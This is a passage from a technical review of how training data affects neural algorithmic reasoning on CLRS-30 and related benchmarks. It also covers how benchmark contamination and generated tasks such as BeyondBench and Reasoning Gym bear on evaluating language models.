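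By this count, more data accounted for 62% of the total gain. But each change's contribution depends on the order in which the changes are made. The hybrid processor was 1.69 points better than the message-passing network with evenly spaced positions and 3.22 points better with random positions. Random positions added 1.88 points for the message-passing network, 3.41 for the hybrid and 3.56 for the processor that uses attention between edges.

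Some of the 8.30-point gain may also come from a change of network rather than from the data. Mahdavi and colleagues don't identify the baseline network, but its average is close to the 60.04% that a fully connected message-passing network scored without hints over all thirty tasks. If that is the baseline, the gain includes the effect of switching to the network used in the later stages, which passes messages along the problem's own edges.

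The amount of data seems to matter more on some tasks than on others. On articulation points, Mahdavi and colleagues used the larger stored set without varying n or p and scored about the same as the 88.32% that Ibarz and colleagues reached with all their changes together. A larger sample of ordinary graphs may therefore be enough for most of the gain on this task. On depth-first search, where the larger set had not helped, Ibarz and colleagues reached 47.79%. Something other than the number of problems must have made the difference there, possibly the varied data, the hints or the new processor.

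Neither study isolates the effect of mixed sizes, varied edge probabilities or varied pattern lengths, because Mahdavi and colleagues kept the original settings and Ibarz and colleagues changed them all at once. Neither study compares fresh problems with an equally varied stored set of 100,000. Fully separating the effects of just four changes (fresh problems, mixed sizes, varied edge probabilities and random positions) would require, for each graph algorithm, a separate training set-up for each of the sixteen combinations.

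*Open-Book Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) kept the test graphs at their original size, varied the size of the training graphs from 4 to 20, and found that performance remained robust. Its network can use additional examples while solving a problem, so the result may not apply to ordinary networks. The experiment also measures sensitivity to training graph size rather than the benefit of mixing sizes.

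### The best current scores and their training data

Since 2022, researchers have made large further gains by changing the network. *GraphIR* (2026) used a language model to guide a search for better processors, judging the candidates on depth-first search alone. The resulting network had about 467,000 weights, almost the same number as the network of Ibarz and colleagues. It scored 94.68% on depth-first search, against 47.79% for the older network, and averaged 89.03% on the other 29 tasks, against 76.95%. Ibarz and colleagues had already trained their network on randomised data, so its architecture had evidently limited its scores.

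*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports the highest averages so far. Its network, like that of Yu and colleagues, keeps a vector for every pair of nodes and updates it by considering every third node. In half of its channels, the network counts the third nodes that pass a learned yes-or-no test and outputs only which of two counts is larger or whether they are equal. A small error in a learned value then has no effect unless it changes the result of a test.

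| Network | Average over 30 tasks | Hints | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer graph network, 2022 | 52.31% | Yes | 1,000 stored problems of size 16 |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 75.98% | Yes | Fresh problems of five sizes |
| Yu and colleagues, best run for each task | 96.64% | On 10 tasks | Official framework |
| Yu and colleagues, runs without hints | 94.81% | No | Official framework |
| Mohsenvand, one network per task | 97.04% | No | 400,000 stored problems of five sizes |
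| Mohsenvand, one network for all tasks | 97.20% | No | The same for each task |

The network with the highest scores did not use online generation. Mohsenvand stored 80,000 problems at each of sizes 4, 7, 11, 13 and 16, and trained each single-task network for 80,000 steps on batches of 32. Each problem therefore came up about 6.4 times, the same average as in Mahdavi and colleagues' 100,000-problem set. This suggests that a large, varied stored set can work about as well as fresh data, although only a direct comparison could confirm it.

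Yu and colleagues also trained for up to 80,000 steps, eight times as many as Ibarz and colleagues, so longer training may explain some of the progress. They probably trained on randomised problems, because they used the official framework with its default settings, and the framework's example program follows the method of Ibarz and colleagues. But the code library of Veličković and colleagues still offers the original 1,000 trajectories alongside a generator for new problems, so a CLRS-30 score is hard to interpret without knowing which a group used.

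The top scores also call for some caution. Mohsenvand tested earlier designs on the official test problems before settling on the final one, and so drew a second test set. Using different versions of the network for different tasks raised the average to 97.98%, but Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results. With every choice as originally planned, the average was 94.77%.

One improvement in the shared network resembles the earlier fixes to node positions. In task scheduling, each job has a deadline, and deadlines grow with the number of jobs. When Mohsenvand divided the deadlines by the problem size, the score rose from 91.85% to 99.07%.

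### Changing only the training graphs

Mohsenvand also tested how different training graphs affect results on one task, using the same type of network throughout. The task is to find strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes in a directed graph that can all reach one another along the edges. Most of the network's wrong answers identified the right component but picked the wrong one of its entry points, the nodes reached by edges from other components. Small random graphs rarely contain components with several entry points.

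With the standard training graphs, the network scored 90.02% on the official test. Mohsenvand then designed training graphs with many such components, which raised the score to 98.21%. An automatic method raised it from 90.02% to 97.12%. This method changed small graphs one edge at a time and added those on which several trained networks disagreed to the training set. The gap between the two methods was wider on bigger problems. At 128 nodes, the network scored 87.4% with the hand-designed graphs and 80.0% with the automatically generated ones.

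The standard set for this task already contained 400,000 problems of five sizes, but its generator rarely produced the necessary cases at sizes of up to sixteen nodes. Drawing fresh problems from the same generator would therefore have been an inefficient way to get them.

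## What does randomised generation leave unsolved?

A generator with random settings still samples from one distribution with fixed limits. If no training problem has more than sixteen nodes, no node has more than fifteen neighbours and no breadth-first search takes more than fifteen steps. On a chain of 64 nodes, the search can take 63 steps, and the generator can't produce a run that long however many problems it draws.

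Some problems within the limits are so rare that a network will probably never train on them. Breadth-first search on sixteen nodes takes fifteen steps only if the graph is a single chain and the search starts at one end. The probability that an ER(16, p) graph is a chain is

(16!/2) × p¹⁵ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁵

This is about 1 in 6 million at p = 0.1 and 1 in 44 million at p = 0.2. With the nine edge probabilities that Ibarz and colleagues used and a random starting node, about one sixteen-node graph in 385 million gives a fifteen-step search. Each of their full training runs included 64,000 graphs of this size, so about one run in 6,000 would contain such a search.

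Larger training graphs would raise the limits, but random graphs also become more alike as they grow. In ER(n, 0.5), the standard deviation of the number of edges is 9.1% of the average at 16 nodes, 2.2% at 64 and 0.09% at 1,600. Drawing p at random varies the density, but for any given p the generator still samples each edge independently, so it rarely produces long chains or two communities joined by a single link. Training on graphs of varied size and density did not stop the six breadth-first networks from flooding long chains of cliques.

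### Why ordinary augmentation fails

DropEdge, a data augmentation method for graphs, deletes random edges but keeps the original answer, which may no longer be correct. Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of depth-first search on a ring, where deleting one edge can reverse every pointer in the correct answer.

A ring of five nodes has edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–1. A search starts at node 1 and always visits the lowest-numbered unexplored neighbour first.

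| Edge deleted | Node 2 points to | Node 3 points to | Node 4 points to | Node 5 points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1–2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3–4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 5–1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Deleting the edge 1–2 forces the search to go round the ring the other way, which makes all four old pointers wrong. Deleting 5–1 changes no pointers, because the search never used that edge. So whether a deletion preserves the labels depends on how the algorithm runs on that graph. Rerunning the algorithm after each deletion would give correct labels, but it would only produce another small labelled graph, which the generator can already supply.

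### Additions that leave the next step unchanged

Hint-ReLIC, the method of Bevilacqua and colleagues, avoids the problem by adding only material that leaves the algorithm's next step unchanged. For example, bubble sort on the list [2, 1, 3] first compares 2 with 1, so a 5 can be added after that pair but not between them. Similarly, if a depth-first search is about to reach node 4 from node 2, attaching higher-numbered nodes to node 4 can't affect that step.

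For each training problem, the method picks a random step of the run and builds an enlarged problem on which the algorithm should behave identically up to that step. It doesn't run the algorithm on the enlarged problem. The network then processes both versions, and the training loss compares its internal representations of the next hint. For a hint at position i, the loss is

−log [exp s(i, i′) / Σ exp s(i, j′)] + α × D

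Here s(i, i′) is the similarity between the representations of the same hint in the original and enlarged problems, and the sum runs over all other positions j in the enlarged problem. D measures how much the resulting probabilities differ between versions, and α is the weight on D. For a parent pointer, this makes the representation of the true parent similar in both versions and different from those of all other candidates, including the added nodes.

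The table gives scores on the benchmark's larger test problems. Bevilacqua and colleagues also gave the network a reversed copy of each pointer hint, so that a node receives information about which nodes point to it, and measured the effect of this change separately.

| Algorithm | Standard hints | Standard hints with reversed pointers | Hint-ReLIC | No hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly connected components | 38.53% | 31.40% | 76.79% | 57.63% |
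| Floyd–Warshall | 46.51% | 46.28% | 72.23% | 40.80% |
| Articulation points | 88.93% | 91.04% | 98.45% | 81.97% |
| Insertion sort | 75.28% | 87.21% | 92.70% | 77.29% |
| Bellman–Ford | 96.67% | 95.02% | 95.54% | 93.26% |
| Binary search | 74.60% | 50.42% | 89.68% | 93.21% |

On insertion sort, the reversed pointers alone account for about 12 of the 17 points gained. They didn't help on strongly connected components or Floyd–Warshall, so the gains there must come from the new loss.

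The enlarged problems had at most one node more than the largest training problem, so Hint-ReLIC doesn't train on runs or neighbourhoods much beyond the old limits. Its success at 64 nodes depends on the network extending the invariance from small additions to large ones. Someone also has to work out which additions are harmless for each algorithm, and Bevilacqua and colleagues accepted approximate answers for some algorithms.

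### When the added material should matter

A network that ignored everything added to a graph would pass any test of invariance, but it would be wrong whenever an addition changed the answer. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, tested for this with minimum spanning trees, where they could prove whether each edit changes the answer. The network labels each edge as in the tree or not.

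Suppose a triangle has edges A–B with weight 1, B–C with weight 2 and A–C with weight 3. Its minimum spanning tree leaves out A–C, the heaviest edge of the cycle. Dong and Qin's three edits would affect this example as follows.

| Edit | Example | Triangle edges in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | | A–B, B–C |
| Bridge graft | Attach a new edge D–E (0.5) through A–D (0.3) | A–B, B–C |
| Two-edge attachment | Attach D–E through both A–D (0.3) and C–E (0.6) | A–B |
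| Weight edit | Lower A–C from 3 to 1.5 | A–B, A–C |

A graft through a single edge creates no cycle that includes an old edge, so every old label stays correct. With two connecting edges, the graft creates the cycle A–D–E–C–B–A, and its heaviest edge, B–C, can no longer be in the tree.

Dong and Qin tested a graph transformer trained on a million 16-node graphs. They took 64-node graphs that it solved perfectly and attached another 64 nodes to each through one edge. This changed at least one of the original answers on 53% to 66% of the graphs, depending on the random seed. Adding the new nodes without connecting them to the original graph had almost the same effect. A transformer trained on 64-node graphs still changed an answer in 16% of such cases, so larger training graphs reduced the problem but did not remove it.

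They then trained networks to give the same answers before and after a bridge graft. The next table shows results for sixteen-node graphs with sixteen added nodes. A violation is any prediction that changes after a bridge graft, and a response is a changed prediction on an edge whose correct label also changed. Where training penalised differing predictions, the table gives results for the highest penalty setting.

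| Training or execution | Violations | Response to two-edge attachment | Response to weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Correct labels on grafted graphs | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Correct labels and penalty | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Penalty only | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
| Loss modelled on Hint-ReLIC | 0.91% | 69.4% | 99.5% |
| Standard training, run block by block | 0.00% | 98.1% | 99.5% |

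Every kind of invariance training reduced violations, but it also made the networks miss many attachments that should have changed their answers. Added material had never changed an answer during training, so the networks could satisfy the objective by learning to ignore it. Accuracy on unedited sixteen-node graphs and the response to weight edits hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only those two measures would have concluded that the training did no harm.

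At 64 nodes, the invariance-trained networks did worse even on unedited graphs, with F1 scores of 0.761 to 0.942, compared with 0.960 to 0.964 for the standard networks. This contrasts with the gains that Bevilacqua and colleagues found on larger problems, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Dong and Qin's transformer had no intermediate steps to imitate, so they applied the loss to its final representations of the edges. Their results therefore don't show that Hint-ReLIC has this fault, but its published accuracy scores couldn't have revealed it.

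The two answer-changing edits differ in other ways besides whether they attach something. Dong and Qin used light connecting edges and redrew each two-edge problem until an old label changed, so they can't tell which feature of these attachments caused the missed responses.

The last row of the table comes from splitting each graph into blocks, parts that stay connected if any single node is removed, and running the standard network on each block separately. A bridge graft adds new blocks but leaves the old ones intact, so it can't affect their labels. Splitting the graphs removed the violations without reducing either response, so the task itself doesn't force a choice between removing violations and preserving the responses. The split only works because membership of the tree can be determined separately within each block. Training on attachments that do change the answer might be a more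 general remedy, but Dong and Qin did not test it.

### Models with a finite set of states

Another approach is to restrict the network so that small problems contain every situation it can encounter. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) built a network that, after each step, converts the continuous vector for each node and edge back into one of a fixed number of states.

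Each node also accepts a message from exactly one neighbour, a restriction called hard attention. Ordinary attention averages over all neighbours, and the average changes with their number. If the right neighbour scores 3 points above all the others, its weight is

e³ / (e³ + d − 1)

for d neighbours. That is 74% with 8 neighbours, 39% with 32 and 1% with 1,600. With hard attention, it is always 100%.

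Numerical values such as edge weights stay outside the states. The network uses them to choose between otherwise equal neighbours, for instance by taking the lightest edge. It can also copy, add or increment them, but it learns only when to do so, because the arithmetic is built in.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained this network with hints on the SALSA-CLRS graphs of up to sixteen nodes. It solved every test graph, up to 1,600 nodes, on all six tasks. On the largest graphs, the pointer graph network, a baseline, got 23.1% of nodes right on depth-first search and 66.8% on Prim's algorithm. Without the conversion to discrete states, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network did no better than such baselines.

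Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could also prove that the trained network was correct. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the one message it accepts, so the possible combinations form a finite list. They checked every combination against the algorithm and verified that the attention picks the right neighbour. If every possible step is correct, a run of any length is also correct. A sixteen-node graph can't contain a thousand-step search, but a collection of such graphs can include every local combination that occurs in the longer search.

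The result depends on hints, which specify the states. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained the network on breadth-first search without hints, it never reached a perfect validation score. The best versions used their k states to record each node's distance from the start and failed at distances greater than k. Using discrete states did not by itself prevent the network from learning a rule tied to the depth of the training graphs. Two node states and two edge states would be too few to encode such a rule, and they argue that a perfect score on varied validation graphs would then imply success at every size.

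#### Sorting with six states

Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the design to insertion sort. Their network arranges the list as a chain and gives each element one of six states, such as "the element being inserted". They trained it on fresh random lists, all of length 16, and it then sorted every test list of length 64 and 128 correctly.

Insertion sort makes n(n − 1)/4 swaps on average when, as here, it moves elements one place at a time, which is 60 swaps for a list of 16 and 4,064 for a list of 128. Training on a single length did no harm, presumably because the network receives no position scalars and carries only states and values from step to step. It therefore has little information from which to learn a rule about length.

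Extra supervision was still essential. When an insertion ends, the next element in line has to become active, but it may be far from the pair just compared. An additional node connected to the whole chain can pass on this information, but it didn't learn to do so without a direct training signal, and the network failed even at length sixteen.

### Proofs for graphs of any size

Two studies give conditions under which a low training loss guarantees correct results on larger graphs. Their main example is the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths.

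In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, the network takes a minimum over neighbours and learns K steps of this algorithm. Its training set is small and carefully chosen, consisting mostly of short chains with particular weights. The loss is

average error + η × number of non-zero weights in the network

A network needs at least mL + mK + K non-zero weights to fit these graphs, where L is the number of message-passing layers and m is the number of layers in each of its smaller component networks. With all three equal to 2, the minimum is 10. An exact implementation of Bellman–Ford reaches this minimum, and any other network that comes close enough to the lowest loss has to behave almost identically. If the loss is within ε of its minimum and the training set has M reachable nodes, then for a true distance x the network's answer h satisfies

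(1 − Mε) x ≤ h ≤ (1 + Mε) x

on every graph with non-negative weights, provided that ε and η are small enough. Random training graphs play no part in the argument. The chains suffice because, once the penalty has removed all spare weights, only a few numbers remain for the data to determine.

In experiments with K = 2, the researchers used a penalty on the size of the weights because gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of weights. On random graphs with 1,000 nodes, the average relative error was 0.35% with the penalty and 1.83% without it. When they applied the trained network three times in a row to compute six steps, the errors were 0.41% and 9.51%. This reuse matters because the theorem covers graphs of any size but only K steps, and a large graph may need many more.

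*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* reduces the training set to K + 1 chains and proves a similar guarantee for a penalty that gradient descent can minimise. But the network must have exactly K layers, the edge weights in the training chains grow exponentially with K, and the input must mark the source node. In tests with up to 1,024 nodes, networks given this mark had errors of around 0.003, while those without it had errors between 0.82 and 0.99.

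The same study explains why its general theorem, which requires a finite training set with an example close to every possible input, doesn't cover some tasks. Suppose the task is to report a node's degree, and the answer can change by at most B per unit of distance between inputs. Complete graphs on 2, 3, 4 and more nodes have degrees of 1, 2, 3 and so on, so any two of them must be at least 1/B apart. A training example can therefore be closer than 1/B to only one of these graphs, and no finite set can cover them all. The theorem thus gives no guarantee if degrees have no upper limit, though a network might still learn to count neighbours.

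Neither study proves that gradient descent will reach a sufficiently low loss, although it did in their experiments. But for Bellman–Ford, a researcher can compare the final loss with its known minimum. A loss near that minimum guarantees performance on larger graphs, which a perfect validation score on CLRS-30 does not.

### Is the algorithm already in the model?

One objection is that these designs succeed because their makers wrote most of the algorithm into them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos largely concede this. They supplied the chain, the six states and the result of every comparison, so the network had to learn only how the states change and when to swap. The Bellman–Ford networks are given the minimum operation and need to learn little more than addition. Dong and Qin likewise describe the division into blocks as part of the algorithm for their tasks.

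The failures show that the networks still had to learn part of the solution. The sorting network failed at length sixteen even with all of its built-in structure, and the Bellman–Ford networks made larger errors when trained without a penalty, although they had the right operation. But in every success described here, people already knew the algorithm and could specify its states or central operation. The closest these studies came to discovering a discrete procedure was an unsuccessful attempt to learn breadth-first search without hints.

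Building an algorithm into a network can still be useful if the network improves on it. In *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, He and Vitercik (2025) designed a network around a classical method for NP-hard problems such as minimum vertex cover, where the goal is to find the set of nodes with the lowest total weight that touches every edge. The classical method is fast and guarantees a cover with at most twice the minimum weight. They proved that their network can reproduce the method exactly. After they added optimal solutions of small problems to the training data, the network found better solutions than the classical method on several tasks, including on larger graphs.

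This is evidence against the claim that such networks can only repeat what their designers already knew. It helps less with exact procedures, because for NP-hard problems a better approximation counts as success. If the network stops without a valid solution, a simple hand-written rule completes the solution, although He and Vitercik report that this is rarely necessary.

### Comparing papers without a common dataset

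Online generation also means that groups no longer all train on the same problems, as they did with the stored training set of CLRS-30. To repeat an experiment exactly, another group needs the generator's code, settings and random seed. Longer training also uses more data, so comparing a run of 80,000 steps with one of 10,000, which uses an eighth as many problems, can't separate the benefit of more data from that of more training.

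Nobody seems to have measured how much this affects published comparisons, but a baseline's scores can change when it is retrained. When Bevilacqua and colleagues retrained the network of Ibarz and colleagues as their baseline, it scored 93.41% on Dijkstra's algorithm, against 96.05% originally, and 87.64% on Prim's algorithm, against 86.39%. Different training problems and different seeds may each explain part of the change. Differences of two or three points between papers are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

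Differences in benchmark choice also make results harder to compare. Mahdavi and colleagues averaged over 24 tasks instead of 30, so their averages aren't comparable with those of other groups. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could compare their discrete network with the best competing hint-trained models on only four tasks, because the groups that built those models had used CLRS-30 instead of SALSA-CLRS and had not yet released their code.

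Fresh training data don't require fresh test data. If two networks each solve half of all graphs and each is tested on its own random sample of 32, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. Testing both on the same graphs removes the part of this noise that comes from one network being given harder graphs. Dong and Qin generated their two-edge attachments from a fixed seed and tested every network on the same 1,000. For between 179 and 354 of these, depending on the seed and training method, the standard transformer responded and an invariance-trained one did not. The reverse happened for only 6 to 16.

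## Do fixed benchmarks mislead in the same way for language models?

Fixed benchmarks can mislead in the same way for language models, whose training data may also include the test problems. Developers train these models on much of the public internet, including the questions and answers of many benchmarks. This hardly matters for graph networks, because researchers who train one on CLRS-30 choose all of its training data and can keep the test problems out.

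Leaked questions and overfitting to a generator need different remedies. Suppose a test asks for sums of ten two-digit numbers. If the questions have leaked, a model may repeat stored answers, and redrawing the numbers will expose this. But a model trained on millions of fresh sums from the same generator may have learned a method that works only for ten two-digit numbers. It would pass the redrawn test and fail only when the sums have more terms or longer numbers.

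### How likely is a leak?

Gaurav Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, estimate the risk with a simple model. A benchmark contains n of the M possible questions, and the training data consist of N random draws from the same M. The chance that at least one test question appears in training is

1 − (1 − n/M)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−nN/M)

In their example, n is 10⁴, M is 10¹² and N is 10¹¹. The exponent is then −1,000, so at least one question almost certainly leaks. But under the same model, the expected share of leaked questions is 1 − e^(−N/M), or only 9.5%. The model also treats training data as random draws. In practice, popular benchmarks exist in many copies online, which raises the risk, while filtering lowers it.

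The effect of a leak also depends on later training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compares models that had benchmark questions in their pre-training data with models that did not. It reports that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked answers, widened the contaminated models' lead on the leaked benchmark but not on an outside one, so the lead on the leaked benchmark was inflated. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also led on the outside benchmark, though by a smaller margin, which suggests they had learned something useful from the leaked questions.

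### CLRS-30 as text

*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) adapts the thirty algorithms of CLRS-30 for language models, using a generator that writes each trajectory as text. For insertion sort, the model receives a list such as [5 2 4 3 1] and must write the new order after each insertion, ending with the sorted list. To save space, the text includes only the variable that becomes the output, so it omits many of the original hints.

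The researchers trained a single copy of Gemma 2B, a small Google model with about two billion parameters, on all thirty algorithms. They chose the training problem sizes separately for each algorithm. Thirteen algorithms, including insertion sort and breadth-first search, had ten sizes between 4 and 31. Quicksort had only sizes 4, 5 and 10, and bridges only 4 and 5, because larger problems would have required too much text. The training set had 10,000 examples of each size for each algorithm, or 2.15 million in total.

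They tested the model on five newly drawn sets of 125 problems at every problem size that fitted, up to 64. They also trained a second copy with randomised positional encodings, which improved generalisation. The benefit faded quickly beyond the largest training size, where the models "barely extrapolate at all". Leaked questions can't explain this, since every test problem was new.

The researchers contrast this result with the performance of graph networks, which handle problems four times the size of those they were trained on. They suspect that writing an answer one token at a time puts language models at a disadvantage. Scoring probably explains part of the difference too. CLRS-Text counts an answer as correct only if the whole final array matches, so one wrong entry fails the problem, as it does under graph accuracy. Most CLRS-30 scores give credit for each correct pointer.

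Google's general-purpose Gemini 1.5 Flash, which received two worked examples instead of training, did worse than the trained Gemma models. The researchers switched off code execution for all the models because textbook algorithms are easy to find online. The models date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

### The reasoning gap

A more direct way to look for leaks is to change the numbers in a question that a model has answered correctly. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) does this for MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 test questions from mathematics competitions. Each converted question consists of three small programs. One draws the inputs, one writes the question and one computes the answer.

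One question asks for the probability that the two Es are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are randomly rearranged. The Es can occupy 21 pairs of places, and six of these pairs are adjacent, so the answer is 15/21, or 5/7. For any word with L letters and exactly two Es, it is

(L − 2)/L

The generator replaces SIXTEEN with a random string of 6 to 16 letters that contains two Es. GPT-4 answered the original correctly but got only one of three generated versions right.

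A model gets credit for functional accuracy only if it answers the original and all three redrawn versions correctly. The reasoning gap is the relative drop:

reasoning gap = (original accuracy − functional accuracy) / original accuracy

GPT-4 answered 1,299 of the 5,000 original questions correctly, or 26.0%. Its functional accuracy, the share of questions it answered correctly in every version, was 10.8%. This relative drop, or gap, of 58.35% was the smallest of any model in the study, and the largest was 80.31%. The gap would be wider without the questions that Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues could not vary, which made up 239 of the 541 counted towards GPT-4's functional accuracy. Among the questions that could be varied and that GPT-4 had originally solved, it answered only 28% correctly in every version.

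They interpret the gap as a measure of memorisation, but it can have other causes. Suppose a model has memorised nothing and solves each version of every question with an independent chance of 80%. It gets all four versions right only 41% of the time, which gives a gap of 49%. With one redrawn version instead of three, the gap would be only 20%. The measured gap was already close to its final value after one redrawn version, so random slips probably matter little here.

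A more serious difficulty is that redrawn questions can be harder than the originals. One question asks for the probability that the product of the numbers from two spinners is a two-digit even number. The original spinners only have numbers below ten, but the generator can instead ask about ten-digit products of five-digit numbers. GPT-4 reported no solution for any of the redrawn versions. The models also answered without special prompts to reason step by step, which Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues expected to narrow the gap.

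The SIXTEEN question also shows that redrawing can miss some shortcuts. A model that had learned to subtract two from the word's length and divide the result by that length would answer every redrawn version correctly, but it would fail on a word with three Es, which this generator never produces. Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that matching a pattern may be enough to answer some of their questions, though they expect this to be rare.

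### BeyondBench and its three guarantees

BeyondBench generates all its questions rather than starting from an existing test. The ICLR 2026 version has 44 tasks in three suites. The Easy suite covers arithmetic and simple list operations, the Medium suite covers number sequences, and the Hard suite covers puzzles such as Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. Gaurav Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models and gave three guarantees against contamination.

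| Guarantee | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems | Recalling the answer to a particular problem | All the problems could have the same size |
| A program confirms that the answer is unique, or finds all valid answers | Marking a correct answer wrong | A shortcut could produce the correct answer |
| Equivalent problems can look different, for example through relabelling | Recognising a problem by its surface | The same narrow rule could solve both versions |

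The first guarantee strongly protects against leaks. Even if a model had trained on 10¹² problems from one task, the chance that a new problem was among them would be below one in a thousand. Gaurav Srivastava and colleagues report in the slides for their conference talk, *BeyondBench* (2026), that access to web search raised scores by only 0.3%, as one would expect if the answers are not online.

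But a large number of problems doesn't imply much variety in size or structure. There are about 2.6 × 10²⁶ lists of eight whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, so a generator limited to these lists would easily meet the guarantee. The standard CLRS-30 training generator would also meet it, since it can produce 2¹²⁰ (about 10³⁶) different graphs, but all of them have sixteen nodes.

BeyondBench varies its problem sizes. According to the slides, lists have 8 to 64 numbers and the Tower of Hanoi has 3 to 12 disks. This makes it harder to pass with a rule that works for only one size. But a rule that works only within these ranges would still get full marks.

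#### Training on the generator

Gaurav Srivastava and colleagues also tested the effect of deliberately training for the benchmark. They fine-tuned five models on about 66,000 generated problems, then tested them on problems generated from a different random seed, with no overlap between the two sets. The overall score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters, rose from 36.1% to 57.4% with fine-tuning and to 56.2% with reinforcement learning on the same data.

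| Suite | Before training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 61.6% | 89.2% |
| Medium | 30.3% | 68.4% |
| Hard | 16.4% | 28.6% |

They compare this with training on the test questions of fixed benchmarks, which raised the same model's score on MATH from 52.4% to 97.8%. The difference is good evidence that their generator prevents memorisation. The experiment doesn't support their further conclusion that models can improve on BeyondBench only by learning genuine algorithms, because the new seed changed the problems but kept the generator's settings. The new problems therefore correspond to the validation set of CLRS-30, on which networks scored close to 100% with rules that failed on larger graphs. A test with longer lists or more disks than in training could have distinguished a general method from a narrow one.

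They attribute the small gain on the Hard suite to a ceiling of about 40% to 45% for NP-complete problems. But one of their five models, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 66.8% on that suite after fine-tuning. NP-completeness describes how difficulty grows with problem size and does not limit accuracy on puzzles of a fixed size.

#### What the published scores show

GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 83.56%, which fell to 66.75% without access to tools. Many models did well up to a certain problem size and then failed abruptly. They solved 80% to 90% of 4 × 4 Sudoku grids but fewer than 10% of 9 × 9 grids, and most open models failed at the Tower of Hanoi with six or more disks.

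A model that applies the same general method to problems of every size can still show a sudden drop in accuracy if it makes occasional errors. The drop need not mean that it has learned a rule for small problems. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right with an independent chance of 99%, it solves 73% of five-disk problems, which need 31 moves, but only 8% of eight-disk problems, which need 255.

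Gaurav Srivastava and colleagues also report that models scoring above 90% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, score only about 50% on "equivalent" generated tasks. The figure behind this claim compares GSM8K with the Hard suite, where tasks such as Sudoku and graph colouring require different skills from school arithmetic. The difference therefore can't measure how much leaks inflate GSM8K scores. Drawing new numbers for GSM8K's own problems would be a fairer test.

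The published *BeyondBench* ranking also doesn't show how well the models of late 2026 would do. According to Ecosyste.ms' page for the project, which copies its documentation, the suite had grown to 79 tasks by mid-2026, but GPT-5 was still first with its old score of 83.56%, and the top five models were all from 2025.

### Training on generated tasks

Generators can also supply training problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators with checkers for this purpose. Settings such as the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word control the difficulty. *TRON* (2026) applies the same approach to images, with 520 visual generators.

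To find out whether such training carries over to new tasks, Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on tasks from one category and tested it on a held-out task from the same category. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra, from 52.3% to 59.7% on algorithmic tasks, and from zero to 3.3% in games. Each test set had only 50 problems, so the smallest gains amount to one or two problems per run.

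They then tested models on categories that were absent from training:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithmic tasks | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Graphs | 19.8% | 28.9% |
| Algebra | Algorithmic tasks | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Algebra | Visual puzzles as text | 6.5% | 4.2% |

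Stojanovski and colleagues take the gains as strong evidence of transferable reasoning, but part of the effect may come from the model learning to give its answer in the right format. Training also rewarded this, and it can raise scores in every category. That would help explain why training on games, where the model made little progress, added 22 points in algebra. A comparison model rewarded only for format would have shown how much of the gain came from learning the format.

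Training on generated mathematics problems had uneven effects on established benchmarks. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, but Llama-3.2-3B gained only 1.1 points. Both models gained half a point on GSM8K, which is less than the standard error.

There is less evidence about transfer to harder problems. Stojanovski and colleagues compared existing models on easy and hard settings of the same generators. On the hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34 points lower on graph tasks and 26 lower on algorithmic tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 30 and 28 points lower. The researchers suggest that the models may be applying solution templates, but these models had not trained on this suite, and any imperfect solver does worse on harder problems.

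In a separate experiment, a model trained to spell words backwards did better when it started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones as it improved than when it saw a mix of all lengths from the start. This shows that the order of difficulty matters, but the test used the same range of lengths as the training, so it didn't measure performance on longer words.

#### Wider generators

Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, argue that many generators are too narrow to teach general skills. They cite earlier evidence that models trained on BlocksWorld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, fail on small variations of it. Whereas Reasoning Gym includes individual puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, Lacombe and colleagues randomly generate the rules, starting position and goal of each planning problem. Their March 2026 suite has only 28 task families, but each covers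 a much wider range of problems.

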